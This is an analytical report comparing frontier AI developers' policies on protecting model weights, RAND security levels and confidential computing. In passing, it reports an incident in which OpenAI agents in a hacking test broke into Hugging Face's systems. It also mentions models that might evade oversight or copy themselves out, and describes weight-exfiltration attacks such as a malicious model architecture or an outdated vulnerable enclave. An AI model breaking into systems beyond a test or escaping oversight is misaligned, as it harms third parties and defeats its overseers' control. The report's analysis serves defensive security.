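The recommended levels are the minimum that Google thinks the whole field should apply, not conditions that each Google model must meet. Under version 3.1, a model that has reached a threshold can go ahead if its security meets the recommended level, or if Google "otherwise" judges the security adequate. The framework gives two examples of the second case. Google's protection might match or exceed what others apply to similar models, or Google might decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

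Suppose a Gemini model reaches the automation threshold while two competitors protect similar models at about SL3. If Google is also at SL3, it could judge its security adequate because it matches theirs, and continue developing the model. Google would never have to reach the SL4 goal, let alone adopt the SL4 measures.

A reasonable argument for this rule is that expensive security at Google does little for the rest of the world if thieves can take an equally capable model from a less careful company. Google says its recommendations will only work if the entire field applies them.

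But if every developer uses the same rule, each can justify waiting for the others to act first. A matching test also requires Google to know how well its competitors protect their weights, and Thiergart noted in 2025 that no company publishes its security level.

Version 3.0 introduced these conditions with "for example", which left room for others. Version 3.1 tightens the wording by dropping "for example", but it has no counterpart to the 2024 sentence about putting development on hold. Instead, it sets out when Google will treat the remaining risk as acceptable.

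Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Google recommends no RAND level for either and instead judges whether the security in place is adequate, which is a weak safeguard for a model that might try to copy itself out.

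In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi sees the same reliance on overall judgment across the industry. He argues that it works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely where managers only want to look safe. He considers the three major labs' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything". His remarks are about how companies assess model capabilities, but they apply at least as well to weight security, where outsiders see much less of the evidence.

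### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's newest frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, announced at the end of September 2026, shows which of these recommendations matter now. In its safety report, which thezvi quotes, Google said it couldn't rule out that the model, without mitigations, was approaching the first cyber threshold, the first weapons threshold for biological information, and the tracked level for evading oversight.

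Google's framework recommends SL2+ for the first two. If Argon crossed both, the framework would call for better protection against insiders and criminal groups, but RAND suggests confidential computing only two levels higher.

The research thresholds, which correspond to SL3 and SL4, look further away by Google's account. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of the work while people stay involved. The first research threshold is met only after a substantial acceleration has happened. Chip features take years to develop, so a company that waited for this threshold before designing hardware protections would probably start too late.

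Google applies protections before a model reaches a threshold when it thinks this is appropriate, and says its actual security may often exceed the levels it recommends. Google could therefore already be using stronger measures than the framework calls for, but the framework doesn't specify them.

### Confidential computing on TPUs

Google trained Argon on TPUs, so Nvidia's progress with confidential GPUs doesn't protect the model during training. Google would need confidential computing in its own chips. It is better placed than most developers to add this because it designs the accelerators, runs the data centres and trains the models, so it doesn't have to persuade a supplier.

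Version 1.0 listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" among the measures for its highest level, but did not say whether such chips existed. In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models on TPUs in a hardware-protected environment. Google presented the service as a way to keep people's data private, even from the company itself.

Protecting user data and protecting model weights require some of the same technology. If Google's administrators can't read the memory that holds a user's question, they probably can't read the weights stored next to it either. But a system built for user privacy doesn't need to hide the weights from Google. Google could load them from ordinary storage, keep the decryption key in an ordinary key service and hold readable copies elsewhere for research, without making the user's question any less private.

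RAND's three SL4 conditions would rule out the ordinary key service. Auditors would also have to look for ways the weights could leak, whereas in a privacy audit they look for ways the user's question could leak.

The 2024 framework connects confidential TPUs to protecting weights, since its highest level describes weights that people generally can't read. It presents this as one option on a scale, without specifying a date or model. By version 3.0, Google had replaced that scale with RAND's goals, which version 3.1 kept. Google can therefore use TPUs with confidential computing to reach SL4, but the framework doesn't commit it to doing so.

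## Anthropic's scaling policy and its confidential inference paper

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, like Google's framework, ties the protection of a model to the harm it could do. Confidential computing has also had a similar history in the two policies. Anthropic listed it in the first version, from September 2023, as a possible part of a future security standard, but the 2024 rewrite and the July 2026 version both omit it. Between those two later versions, Anthropic and Pattern Labs published their paper on confidential inference, which explains how a developer could build such a system.

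### The policy before the RAND report

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The ASL numbers don't correspond to RAND's security levels. In 2023, ASL-2 covered existing models, and ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

Anthropic (2023) based its security measures on RAND's then-forthcoming report and consulted its authors. ASL-3 was supposed to make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states. The measures included central storage of the weights, access through managed interfaces instead of downloads, and a cap on queries per login. They are close to RAND's SL3 list and, like that list, do not protect the weights in the memory of a running machine.

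Anthropic's scaling policy mentions confidential computing only in its early thoughts on ASL-4. Anthropic wanted theft at that level to be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even if a significant number of employees and the model itself helped the thieves. It said it didn't yet know the right measures, but guessed they might include secure rooms like those intelligence agencies use, top-tier penetration testing and confidential computing. This goal was stricter than RAND's SL4, which covers only the standard operations of state-backed groups.

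### Which attackers each version covers

| Version | Attackers covered | Role of RAND's report | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | ASL-3: non-state groups, with some defence against states; ASL-4 sketch: states with inside help | Basis for the list of measures | Possible part of ASL-4 |
| 2.0, October 2024 | ASL-3: criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, untargeted state campaigns | One of several guides | Absent |
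| 2.1, March 2025 | ASL-3 as before; ASL-4: states, measures undecided | No level named | Absent |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 without insiders who can get access to systems that process weights | One of several guides | Absent |
| 3.0 to 3.4, February to July 2026 | Company plan: at least ASL-3; advice to the industry: well-resourced attackers, including states | "Roughly in line with RAND SL4", in the advice only | Absent |

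Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced most of the specific measures with a required outcome, strong protection against most attackers. It covers roughly the same attackers as RAND's OC3 and excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic justified this by promising further tests to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm.

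RAND's report became one item in a list of guidance that Anthropic would follow "where appropriate", alongside general standards such as NIST's catalogue of controls. Anthropic didn't name any of RAND's levels. It expected to use encryption, but didn't specify whether it would encrypt weights while they were in use.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 measures after RAND's report came out. A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that RAND had published the report in May 2024 and the list had never appeared.

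Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined an ASL-4 Security Standard by its purpose, which was to protect against theft by states. The policy required at least this standard for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and Anthropic expected to need it for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. Anthropic left the specific measures to a later update but never supplied them, because the next major version dropped fixed lists of controls for future levels.

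### The insiders that ASL-3 excludes

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard in version 2.2 of its scaling policy. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version also excluded any "sophisticated" insider, defined as someone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 therefore covers an employee in an unrelated department but not an engineer who runs the servers.

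RAND's OC3 includes insiders with legitimate access, so in this respect ASL-3 requires less than SL3. The group ASL-3 excludes includes the people a TEE would restrict most, such as administrators who could copy weights out of a server's memory. Because ASL-3 doesn't require Anthropic to stop them, the company has less reason to adopt confidential computing.

Anthropic argued that the ASL-3 weapons threat comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) were more likely than theft to cause this, and that the few employees who could steal the weights didn't change the risk much. This argument works if an employee sells the weights to one careful buyer, but it is weaker if the employee posts them online, because Anthropic can fix a jailbreak but can't recall leaked weights.

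### The protections of May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It called this a precaution because it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic scientific training make weapons. Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, staff computers could run only approved software, and Anthropic had tightened its process for changing its systems. It had also begun to limit outgoing bandwidth from the environments that hold the weights.

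The limit relies on the weights being large, which makes a theft easier for Anthropic's security systems to notice and block. Anthropic described these controls as preliminary. It expected eventually to set the limits so low that even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would struggle to get the weights out before being caught. It also said that setting the limits had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

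Most of the measures Anthropic described fit RAND's SL3, but it had also started limiting outgoing data, which RAND doesn't ask for as a general measure until SL4. RAND wants a fixed limit enforced by hardware, whereas Anthropic gave no figure and relied partly on detecting the theft. An attacker who knew what normal traffic looked like could try to stay below the level that would trigger an alarm.

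The controls Anthropic described did not include confidential computing, so an intruder who controlled a server running Claude might have been able to read the weights from memory. The intruder would then have had to get them past the bandwidth limit. Starting with the limit made practical sense because a developer can restrict its own network traffic without waiting for new chips or rewriting the software that runs its models.

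### SL4 as advice to the industry

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. RAND's SL4 appears only in the advice to the industry. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, applies it to two thresholds:

| Threshold in version 3.4 | Advice to the industry | Anthropic's own security plan |
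|---|---|---|
| A model can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Security likely "roughly in line with RAND SL4" | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use |
| A model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Security likely "roughly in line with RAND SL4" | "Moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and central logging of all critical AI development |

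Anthropic's reason for the split is that a developer that stops to improve its security while others continue may only hand the lead to less careful companies. It says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. Google makes a similar argument, but Anthropic sets out when competitors' behaviour would bind it:

- If Anthropic clearly has the lead with a highly capable model, meaning one past the automated research threshold, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.
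- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their protections and delay until it does.

In either situation, something like SL4 could become a condition for going ahead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. The first commitment also lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

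SL4 looks low for the research threshold. Anthropic wants a strong argument that even teams backed by top-tier states won't become significantly more dangerous by stealing the weights. A model that could replace a leading laboratory's entire research staff would probably be among the few top-priority targets that SL5 is for. Anthropic leaves room for a higher level by saying that the level depends on the strongest plausible attackers. It does not count developers and other actors bound by a credible safety regime among those attackers, since they would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights.

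*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda published in July 2026, describes frontier policies as requiring stronger controls from ASL-4 up, possibly including confidential computing. That is close to Anthropic's 2023 wording, though Anthropic was then guessing at future measures, not requiring them. It doesn't fit the policy in force when the agenda came out, because by then Anthropic used ASLs only to describe its existing protections and had no ASL-4 security standard for a future model to meet.

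A developer that followed Anthropic's advice and read "RAND SL4" as the full benchmark would still find confidential computing on RAND's list, with the qualifier "when available". But Anthropic says "roughly" RAND SL4 and prefers strong arguments to lists of controls, so a developer could follow the advice without a TEE.

### The parts of the confidential inference system

Anthropic and Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) published the paper in June 2025, a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3. It deals with attackers that ASL-3 leaves out, such as an insider who controls the host.

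The paper divides the people involved into the model's owner, the user and the service provider that runs the machines. Each regards the other two as possible thieves. The system that has to satisfy all of them has three components:

- **The inference service** runs on the provider's machine. It consists of the TEE and some ordinary programs that start it and carry its messages. The TEE has no network connection of its own and communicates only through one predefined channel to the host.
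- **Model provisioning** is the process of encrypting the finished model and controlling who can decrypt it.
- **The build environment** is where programmers write and package the software that will run inside the TEE.

The paper covers only the stage when a model is answering questions, so it offers no design for training in a TEE.

### Where to keep the key

The main decision in model provisioning is where to run the service that holds the decryption key:

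| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service, in the developer's account | Convenient, and may already support checking a TEE's attestation | The provider, or anyone who takes over the account, may be able to decrypt the weights |
| A machine the developer controls | The provider can't change the rules for releasing the key | The developer has to protect the keys, secure an outside connection and check attestation correctly |
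| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the TEE | The developer still has to build the service, and some TEEs can't store a key across a restart |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that RAND's rules for SL4 and SL5 effectively require the third arrangement, but their reference design uses an outside key service. They suggest keeping a TEE running permanently so the key can stay in its encrypted memory, though this adds engineering work.

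For especially risky models that rely on an outside service for decryption, the confidential inference paper suggests keeping that service disconnected until a server needs to load the weights. A server that loads a model once and runs it for a month needs the key for only a few minutes, so an attacker who gained permission to decrypt would usually find the service disconnected.

The size of the weights complicates encryption. AES-GCM, one of the ciphers the paper mentions, can encrypt at most about 69 GB per message. A developer would have to split 1 TB of weights into at least 15 messages and give each a different starting value, because reusing a starting value under the same key can expose the data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a developer could exceed a cipher's limits more easily with weights than with ordinary data, especially if it encrypts many models, or many copies of one,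 with the same key.

### Systemic and introduced risks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the remaining risks into systemic and introduced risks. Systemic risks come from flaws in the components that every such system relies on, such as the processor, the accelerator, the hypervisor or the encryption algorithms. Introduced risks come from how a developer designs, builds or configures its own system, and they can exist even if all the components are sound.

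The physical attacks on Intel and AMD processors that researchers published later in 2025 illustrate systemic risk. The developer can't repair the chip, so it has to follow the news, install updates and perhaps change suppliers. At SL5, RAND also recommends a team that looks for unknown flaws in components that protect the weights, which would include the TEE.

The developer is usually responsible for fixing an introduced risk. For example, an old, flawed TEE program can still decrypt the weights if the developer forgot to remove its permission. The paper calls an attack that uses such a program "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is another name for a TEE), and better chips would not prevent it.

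Programmers can also introduce a risk before the system runs. The paper cites a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference that showed that build tools for Intel's TEE were downloaded over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have replaced those tools with versions that added malicious code to any program the developer built. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend starting from an empty software image and adding only what the program needs.

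Whether a risk is systemic or introduced depends on how much the developer builds itself. The paper classifies a key service's failure to check attestation signatures correctly as a systemic risk, which makes sense if the service belongs to the cloud provider. If the developer writes its own service, the same mistake is an introduced risk. RAND's rule that only the TEE may hold the key therefore reduces dependence on a supplier but gives the developer more code in which to make serious mistakes.

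### The design against RAND's SL4 conditions

Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote RAND's three conditions for a TEE at SL4, but their design doesn't automatically meet them.

The design's **physical protection** depends on the hardware. The paper mentions physical attacks as a systemic risk and notes that some systemic risks may fall outside the threat model. It sets no minimum for tamper resistance, so a developer could follow the design closely on hardware that fails RAND's condition.

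The reference design fails the requirement on **the key**, while the version with a key service inside the TEE can pass. But if the developer's provisioning machine creates the data key that encrypts the weights, an intruder on that machine could copy the data key, even though the TEE holds the key that protects it. A strict reading of RAND would require the TEE to generate both keys and encrypt the weights itself.

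The paper's requirements for **the code** go further than RAND's. It calls for every party to be able to audit the source, and for some way to confirm that the finished program matches it. But the design also calls for a generic loader that can run many models and receives the model's architecture as encrypted data. Auditors who approved the loader would not necessarily have seen the architecture, which determines what the loader computes. A corrupt engineer at the developer might be able to supply an architecture that returns pieces of the weights as if they were answers. To meet RAND's condition, the loader would have to restrict what an architecture can do, or auditors would have to approve each architecture.

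### A design, not a deployment

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe design principles and sketch a system, but they don't claim that Claude runs on one. They cite two implementations, a sample project from Amazon and an exploratory academic project on Nvidia's H100, and both protect users' data. They cite no working system that protects a model's weights.

The scaling policy gives no sign that this had changed by July 2026. Anthropic's plans in version 3.4 include maintaining its ASL-3 protections and pursuing the moonshot research. The policy doesn't name the moonshot projects, though confidential computing could be one of them. Anthropic sets out more specific security goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, and describes them as public goals it will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

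## OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI called for confidential computing on AI chips 27 days before RAND published its final report. It has published two safety policies since then, and their security sections mention neither confidential computing nor a RAND security level.

### The call of May 2024

OpenAI's post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (3 May 2024) lists six measures that OpenAI thought would need research and investment. The first is "trusted computing for AI accelerators". Trusted computing is a broad term for hardware that can prove its identity and what it is running, and OpenAI gives confidential computing as its example. The other measures are isolation of networks and cloud customers, better data centre security, audits designed for AI, the use of AI in cyber defence, and redundancy backed by continued security research.

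OpenAI hoped that future accelerators would have three properties:

- A GPU could prove that it is genuine and that nobody has altered it.
- Weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded on the GPU, so an intruder on the host or in the storage system would find only scrambled data.
- Each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity. A developer could then encrypt weights for one GPU or a group of them, and a user could encrypt a question for the GPUs that will answer it.

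Encrypting the weights for a group of machines would avoid making a separate encrypted copy for each one, which a strict reading of RAND's SL4 entry requires. But OpenAI's list, unlike RAND's, doesn't require the chip to resist physical attack and doesn't restrict what the code that decrypts the weights may send out. OpenAI discusses physical security separately, as a matter for the data centre, and suggests research on remote "kill switches" that could wipe data after a break-in.

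OpenAI called confidential computing on GPUs "still nascent" and noted that CPU versions had had vulnerabilities. It wrote that success was "far from given" and gave this as a reason to invest early. It set a firmer requirement for cloud companies, that weights "must not be accessible by unauthorized cloud engineers or datacenter technicians". OpenAI doesn't say it would use confidential computing to meet this requirement.

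OpenAI's post predates RAND's final report, published on 30 May, and does not mention RAND, so it is better described as reaching a similar conclusion in parallel than as adopting the report. Each could still have influenced the other, since RAND's interim report was already out and many of RAND's interviewees came from frontier AI companies.

Both documents also compare weights with the private keys of root certificate authorities. RAND models its sealed SL5 device on how these authorities protect their keys, while OpenAI points out that an authority can keep its key offline but a model has to be online to be useful. RAND's device would address this by staying connected and never releasing the weights. OpenAI also objects that existing secure hardware can perform only a few kinds of operation, which was true of every product on sale in 2024 that came close to RAND's design.

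### The Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's counterpart to Google's framework and Anthropic's scaling policy. In the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), OpenAI promised security "appropriately tailored" to models with high or critical risk, to prevent their theft.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets two capability thresholds, High for models that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that could open new ones. OpenAI requires security practices for High models that include layered defences, strict limits on access, approval of critical changes by several people, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits.

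OpenAI aligns these practices with ISO 27001, SOC 2, NIST SP 800-53 and FedRAMP, which are general standards and audit schemes for information security. None of them is a scale for protecting model weights. OpenAI adds that newer AI standards may help, repeating a passage from its 2024 post almost word for word and naming the same two efforts by the Cloud Security Alliance and NIST. Whoever drafted the security section probably had the post at hand. They kept its remarks on audits but left out the first measure on its list, trusted computing for accelerators.

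The closest OpenAI's framework comes to mentioning confidential computing is its call for "hardware-backed security" for access to critical resources. This could include trusted execution environments (TEEs), but the phrase appears next to "modern authentication standards", so it more likely refers to measures such as hardware login keys, which RAND asks for at SL2.

OpenAI's requirements are hard to judge because they aren't tied to a RAND level. OpenAI plans for external and internal adversaries but doesn't specify how capable they are, so a company could meet all the requirements whether its defences would stop only a criminal gang or also a foreign intelligence service. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about version 2, approves of the general direction but complains that "it's impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these".

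OpenAI's policy lets it lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but it must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. The last condition makes the policy stricter in one respect than Google's, under which matching competitors can be enough.

### What OpenAI published in 2026

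OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

The security section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption of weights "at rest and in transit" but doesn't mention protecting them in use. It also lists approval by several people, detailed logs, limits on how fast staff can query the weights through interfaces, and restricted outgoing traffic wherever a model runs. Most of these measures resemble those on RAND's lists for SL2 and SL3. OpenAI calls its list non-exhaustive, so the company may do more than it describes.

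On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In response, OpenAI promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", among other controls, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

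Later documents give slightly more detail. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, mentions "checkpoint encryption", and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes protecting checkpoints with encryption and stricter access controls. Encrypting a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights, protects the weights at rest but not in use.

OpenAI said little about theft in its case for releasing Astra. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, sets out two ways the model could cause severe harm in cyberspace, through use by malicious people or through its own unauthorised actions. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In a test of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of such requests, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. OpenAI also runs classifiers that look for abuse and monitors that can stop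 a task.

A stolen copy of the model would not include the classifiers or monitors. It would still have the trained refusals, but Thiergart pointed out in her 2025 talk that a thief can remove safety training. OpenAI's argument for releasing Astra therefore depends on keeping the weights secret, the part of its protection that the company explains least.

The emphasis on misbehaving models is clearly a response to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes the company's priorities as monitoring, alignment and containment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes training inside sandboxes and virtual machines, on clusters with no connection to the internet.

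A sandbox can't replace a TEE, because it doesn't protect the model from outside access. Cutting a training cluster off from the internet helps contain the model and also leaves a thief who gets in with no easy way to send the weights out. RAND asks for this general kind of isolation at SL4, along with hardware limits on whatever data still leaves. OpenAI may thus have moved toward part of SL4 while trying to contain its models.

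OpenAI's written security requirements lagged behind its Astra model. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, because version 2 lists required security practices only for High. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the rewrite was still under way. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September.

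OpenAI appears to have kept working on the hardware. Its undated job advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* refers to the company's "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements" but doesn't list them. OpenAI's security statement for its programme of partnerships with other countries also links to the May 2024 post. The technique would matter most in data centres abroad, where other people control the building.

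### Which policies name what

The table compares the newest policies of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, together with OpenAI's 2024 post and its 2026 posts on Astra.

| Document | Names a RAND level | Names confidential computing | Ties the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Yes, from "SL2+" to SL4 | No; version 1.0 (May 2024) listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" | Only in version 1.0, at roughly SL5 |
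| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Yes, as advice to the industry: "roughly in line with RAND SL4" | No; version 1.0 (September 2023) guessed that ASL-4 might include it | No |
| OpenAI, infrastructure post, 3 May 2024 | No | Yes: it "offers the promise of protecting model weights" | No |
| OpenAI, security controls in Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | No; names "ISO 27001, SOC2, NIST SP 800-53, and FedRAMP" | No; nearest phrase is "hardware-backed security" | No |
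| OpenAI, security section of the Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | No; names ISO and SOC 2 | No; encryption "at rest and in transit" | No |
| OpenAI, three posts on Astra, 7 August, 1 September and 3 September 2026 | No | No; "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" | No |

Only Google's 2024 framework connected confidential computing to a RAND level. OpenAI named the technique once, in a post that committed it to nothing.

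*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, including those of Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42. It used 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

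Stelling and colleagues place protection against theft under risk treatment, where the median score was 21 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion in that category would have scored 54 percent. They found that most companies promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance, and use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions. Such wording wouldn't commit a company to using a TEE even if its policy named one.

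These scores measure whether a policy contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. They also combine many kinds of safeguard, so they don't show which attackers a company plans to stop. To show that, a policy would have to name a security level or be equally specific.

### Did the laboratories reach the same conclusion independently?

The 2026 research agenda by Gekker and colleagues makes a stronger claim than the table supports. It states that leading laboratories "have independently identified confidential computing as essential for protecting their most capable models", and cites OpenAI's post, the confidential inference paper and Google's framework. Each source bears on the claim, but none fully supports it:

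- **OpenAI** did reach its view without citing RAND, but it called the technology promising and its success uncertain, which is weaker than "essential". The agenda lists the post without a date, under the title of OpenAI's trust portal.
- **Anthropic** wrote its paper with Pattern Labs, whose co-founder Dan Lahav had also co-written RAND's 2024 report, so its conclusion and RAND's are hardly independent.
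- **Google DeepMind** had already cited RAND's working paper in version 1.0 of its framework. The agenda dates that version to 2025 and describes it as specifying confidential computing for the highest-risk models, although Google assigned no model to the level that included the technique and has since dropped the mention.

Lahav and Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author in 2024, both helped write the agenda. This doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but RAND, the agenda and the Anthropic paper agree partly because the same people are repeating a view they already held.

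The agenda includes new evidence from a workshop where 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated possible security projects. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights, similar to RAND's SL5 device, ranked eighth.

A few top scores heavily influence these rankings. Participants scored each project from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging. A project that all 14 participants rated 4 would average 10, but if three of them rated it 5 instead, the average would rise to about 29. Confidential computing's fourth place could therefore mean that most participants thought it very important, or that several thought it vital and the rest were lukewarm.

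Confidential computing isn't among the ten most cost-effective projects. The researchers ranked projects by dividing importance by the effort required and by the number of existing efforts plus one, which lowers the rank of projects that others are already pursuing. Gekker and colleagues write that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring confidential computing to production systems. The agenda gives no source for this claim, but if it is correct, more of the work is under way than the policies suggest. The agenda also describes the gap between demonstrations and production systems as substantial.

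### The chips that developers use

A developer's choice of chips limits the security it can promise. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a post on the blog elsiejang1, compares the accelerators that the main American laboratories use, drawing on public documentation and a workshop that the Confidential Computing Consortium hosted in October 2025.

| Accelerator | Protection on the chip | Developers that use it or plan to |
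|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and Blackwell | Yes | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| AMD Instinct | None of its own; a TEE on the main processor can extend to it over an encrypted link | OpenAI |
| Google TPU | Secure startup, but no memory encryption | Google, Anthropic |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | No memory encryption; Amazon's Nitro system protects the surrounding machine | Anthropic |

According to elsiejang1, even the H100 protects its memory with access controls instead of encrypting it while the chip runs, leaves some of its communication with the host readable, and doesn't support confidential computing for large-scale training.

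Anthropic and OpenAI both use several kinds of chip, and a thief would look for the least secure. A developer could keep its most valuable model on Nvidia hardware, but it would then give up the capacity of its other chips for that model. Gekker and colleagues count Trainium and AMD's chips as available TEE hardware. The disagreement about these chips is probably over whether a TEE on the main processor counts.

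TPU support for confidential computing is especially unclear. A Google representative said at the workshop that TPUs did not yet support it on the accelerator and that more demand might lead Google to add it to the roadmap. A month later, Google announced Private AI Compute, whose protection may come mostly from the systems around the chip.

The blogger learned at the workshop that Nvidia began its research on confidential GPUs because one customer asked for it. If developers wrote the requirement into their safety policies, chipmakers would have a clearer reason to build the feature, but the newest policies in the table don't mention it.

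### How secure the laboratories are in practice

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, though some still seemed to be much lower. She gave no method or list of measures. Her estimate was apparently based on her contact with the companies through the SL5 Task Force, then a group of about 40 people.

In the same talk, Thiergart mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, which suggests that even SL2 was incomplete in places. RAND's SL2 list allows weights only on servers, so a laboratory that permitted this would fail the SL2 benchmark, regardless of which attackers it might stop in practice.

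The estimate was well over a year old when OpenAI released Astra, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both described tighter controls since. It is also of little use for judging whether a laboratory uses confidential computing. RAND told companies to start on the technique early, so a laboratory at SL3 could already be running some models in TEEs, and one working towards SL4 could have started with guards, separate rooms and limits on outgoing data instead.

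## The European code of practice and United States policy

Unlike RAND, governments can require developers to protect their weights. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't define "adequate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Drafts of the Code called for security at RAND's SL3. The final text doesn't set a RAND level, but it lists confidential computing among its security measures.

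### Who has to follow the Code

The Code is voluntary, and a provider may show that it complies with the Act in some other way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed it in 2025.

The code's security commitments apply to models "with systemic risk", which under the EU AI Act usually means models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) exempts a model from these commitments if at least one model that anyone can download is more capable, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. Providers must protect other models during development as well as public use, until they publish the weights or securely delete them.

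The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. From then on it could demand information, ask for access to a model or order a recall. The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement and receives the signatories' reports.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought the chapter might also shape expectations in other countries.

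### How the drafts used RAND's levels

Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the Code in four rounds, with comments from about 1,000 participants. The European Commission announced the first draft on 14 November 2024 in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The draft left the level of security open and asked which cybersecurity standards should apply, according to Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

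The next two drafts answered with RAND's levels, but they used the levels differently.

| Text | Attackers to stop | What it took from RAND | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Well-resourced non-state groups and insiders | The SL3 benchmark; SL4 or above encouraged against states | On the required list, "once available and practical" |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | The same, with AI systems counted as possible insiders | The SL3 goal "or equivalent"; the SL4 goal if the provider foresees OC4 attackers | An illustrative example, "if feasible" |
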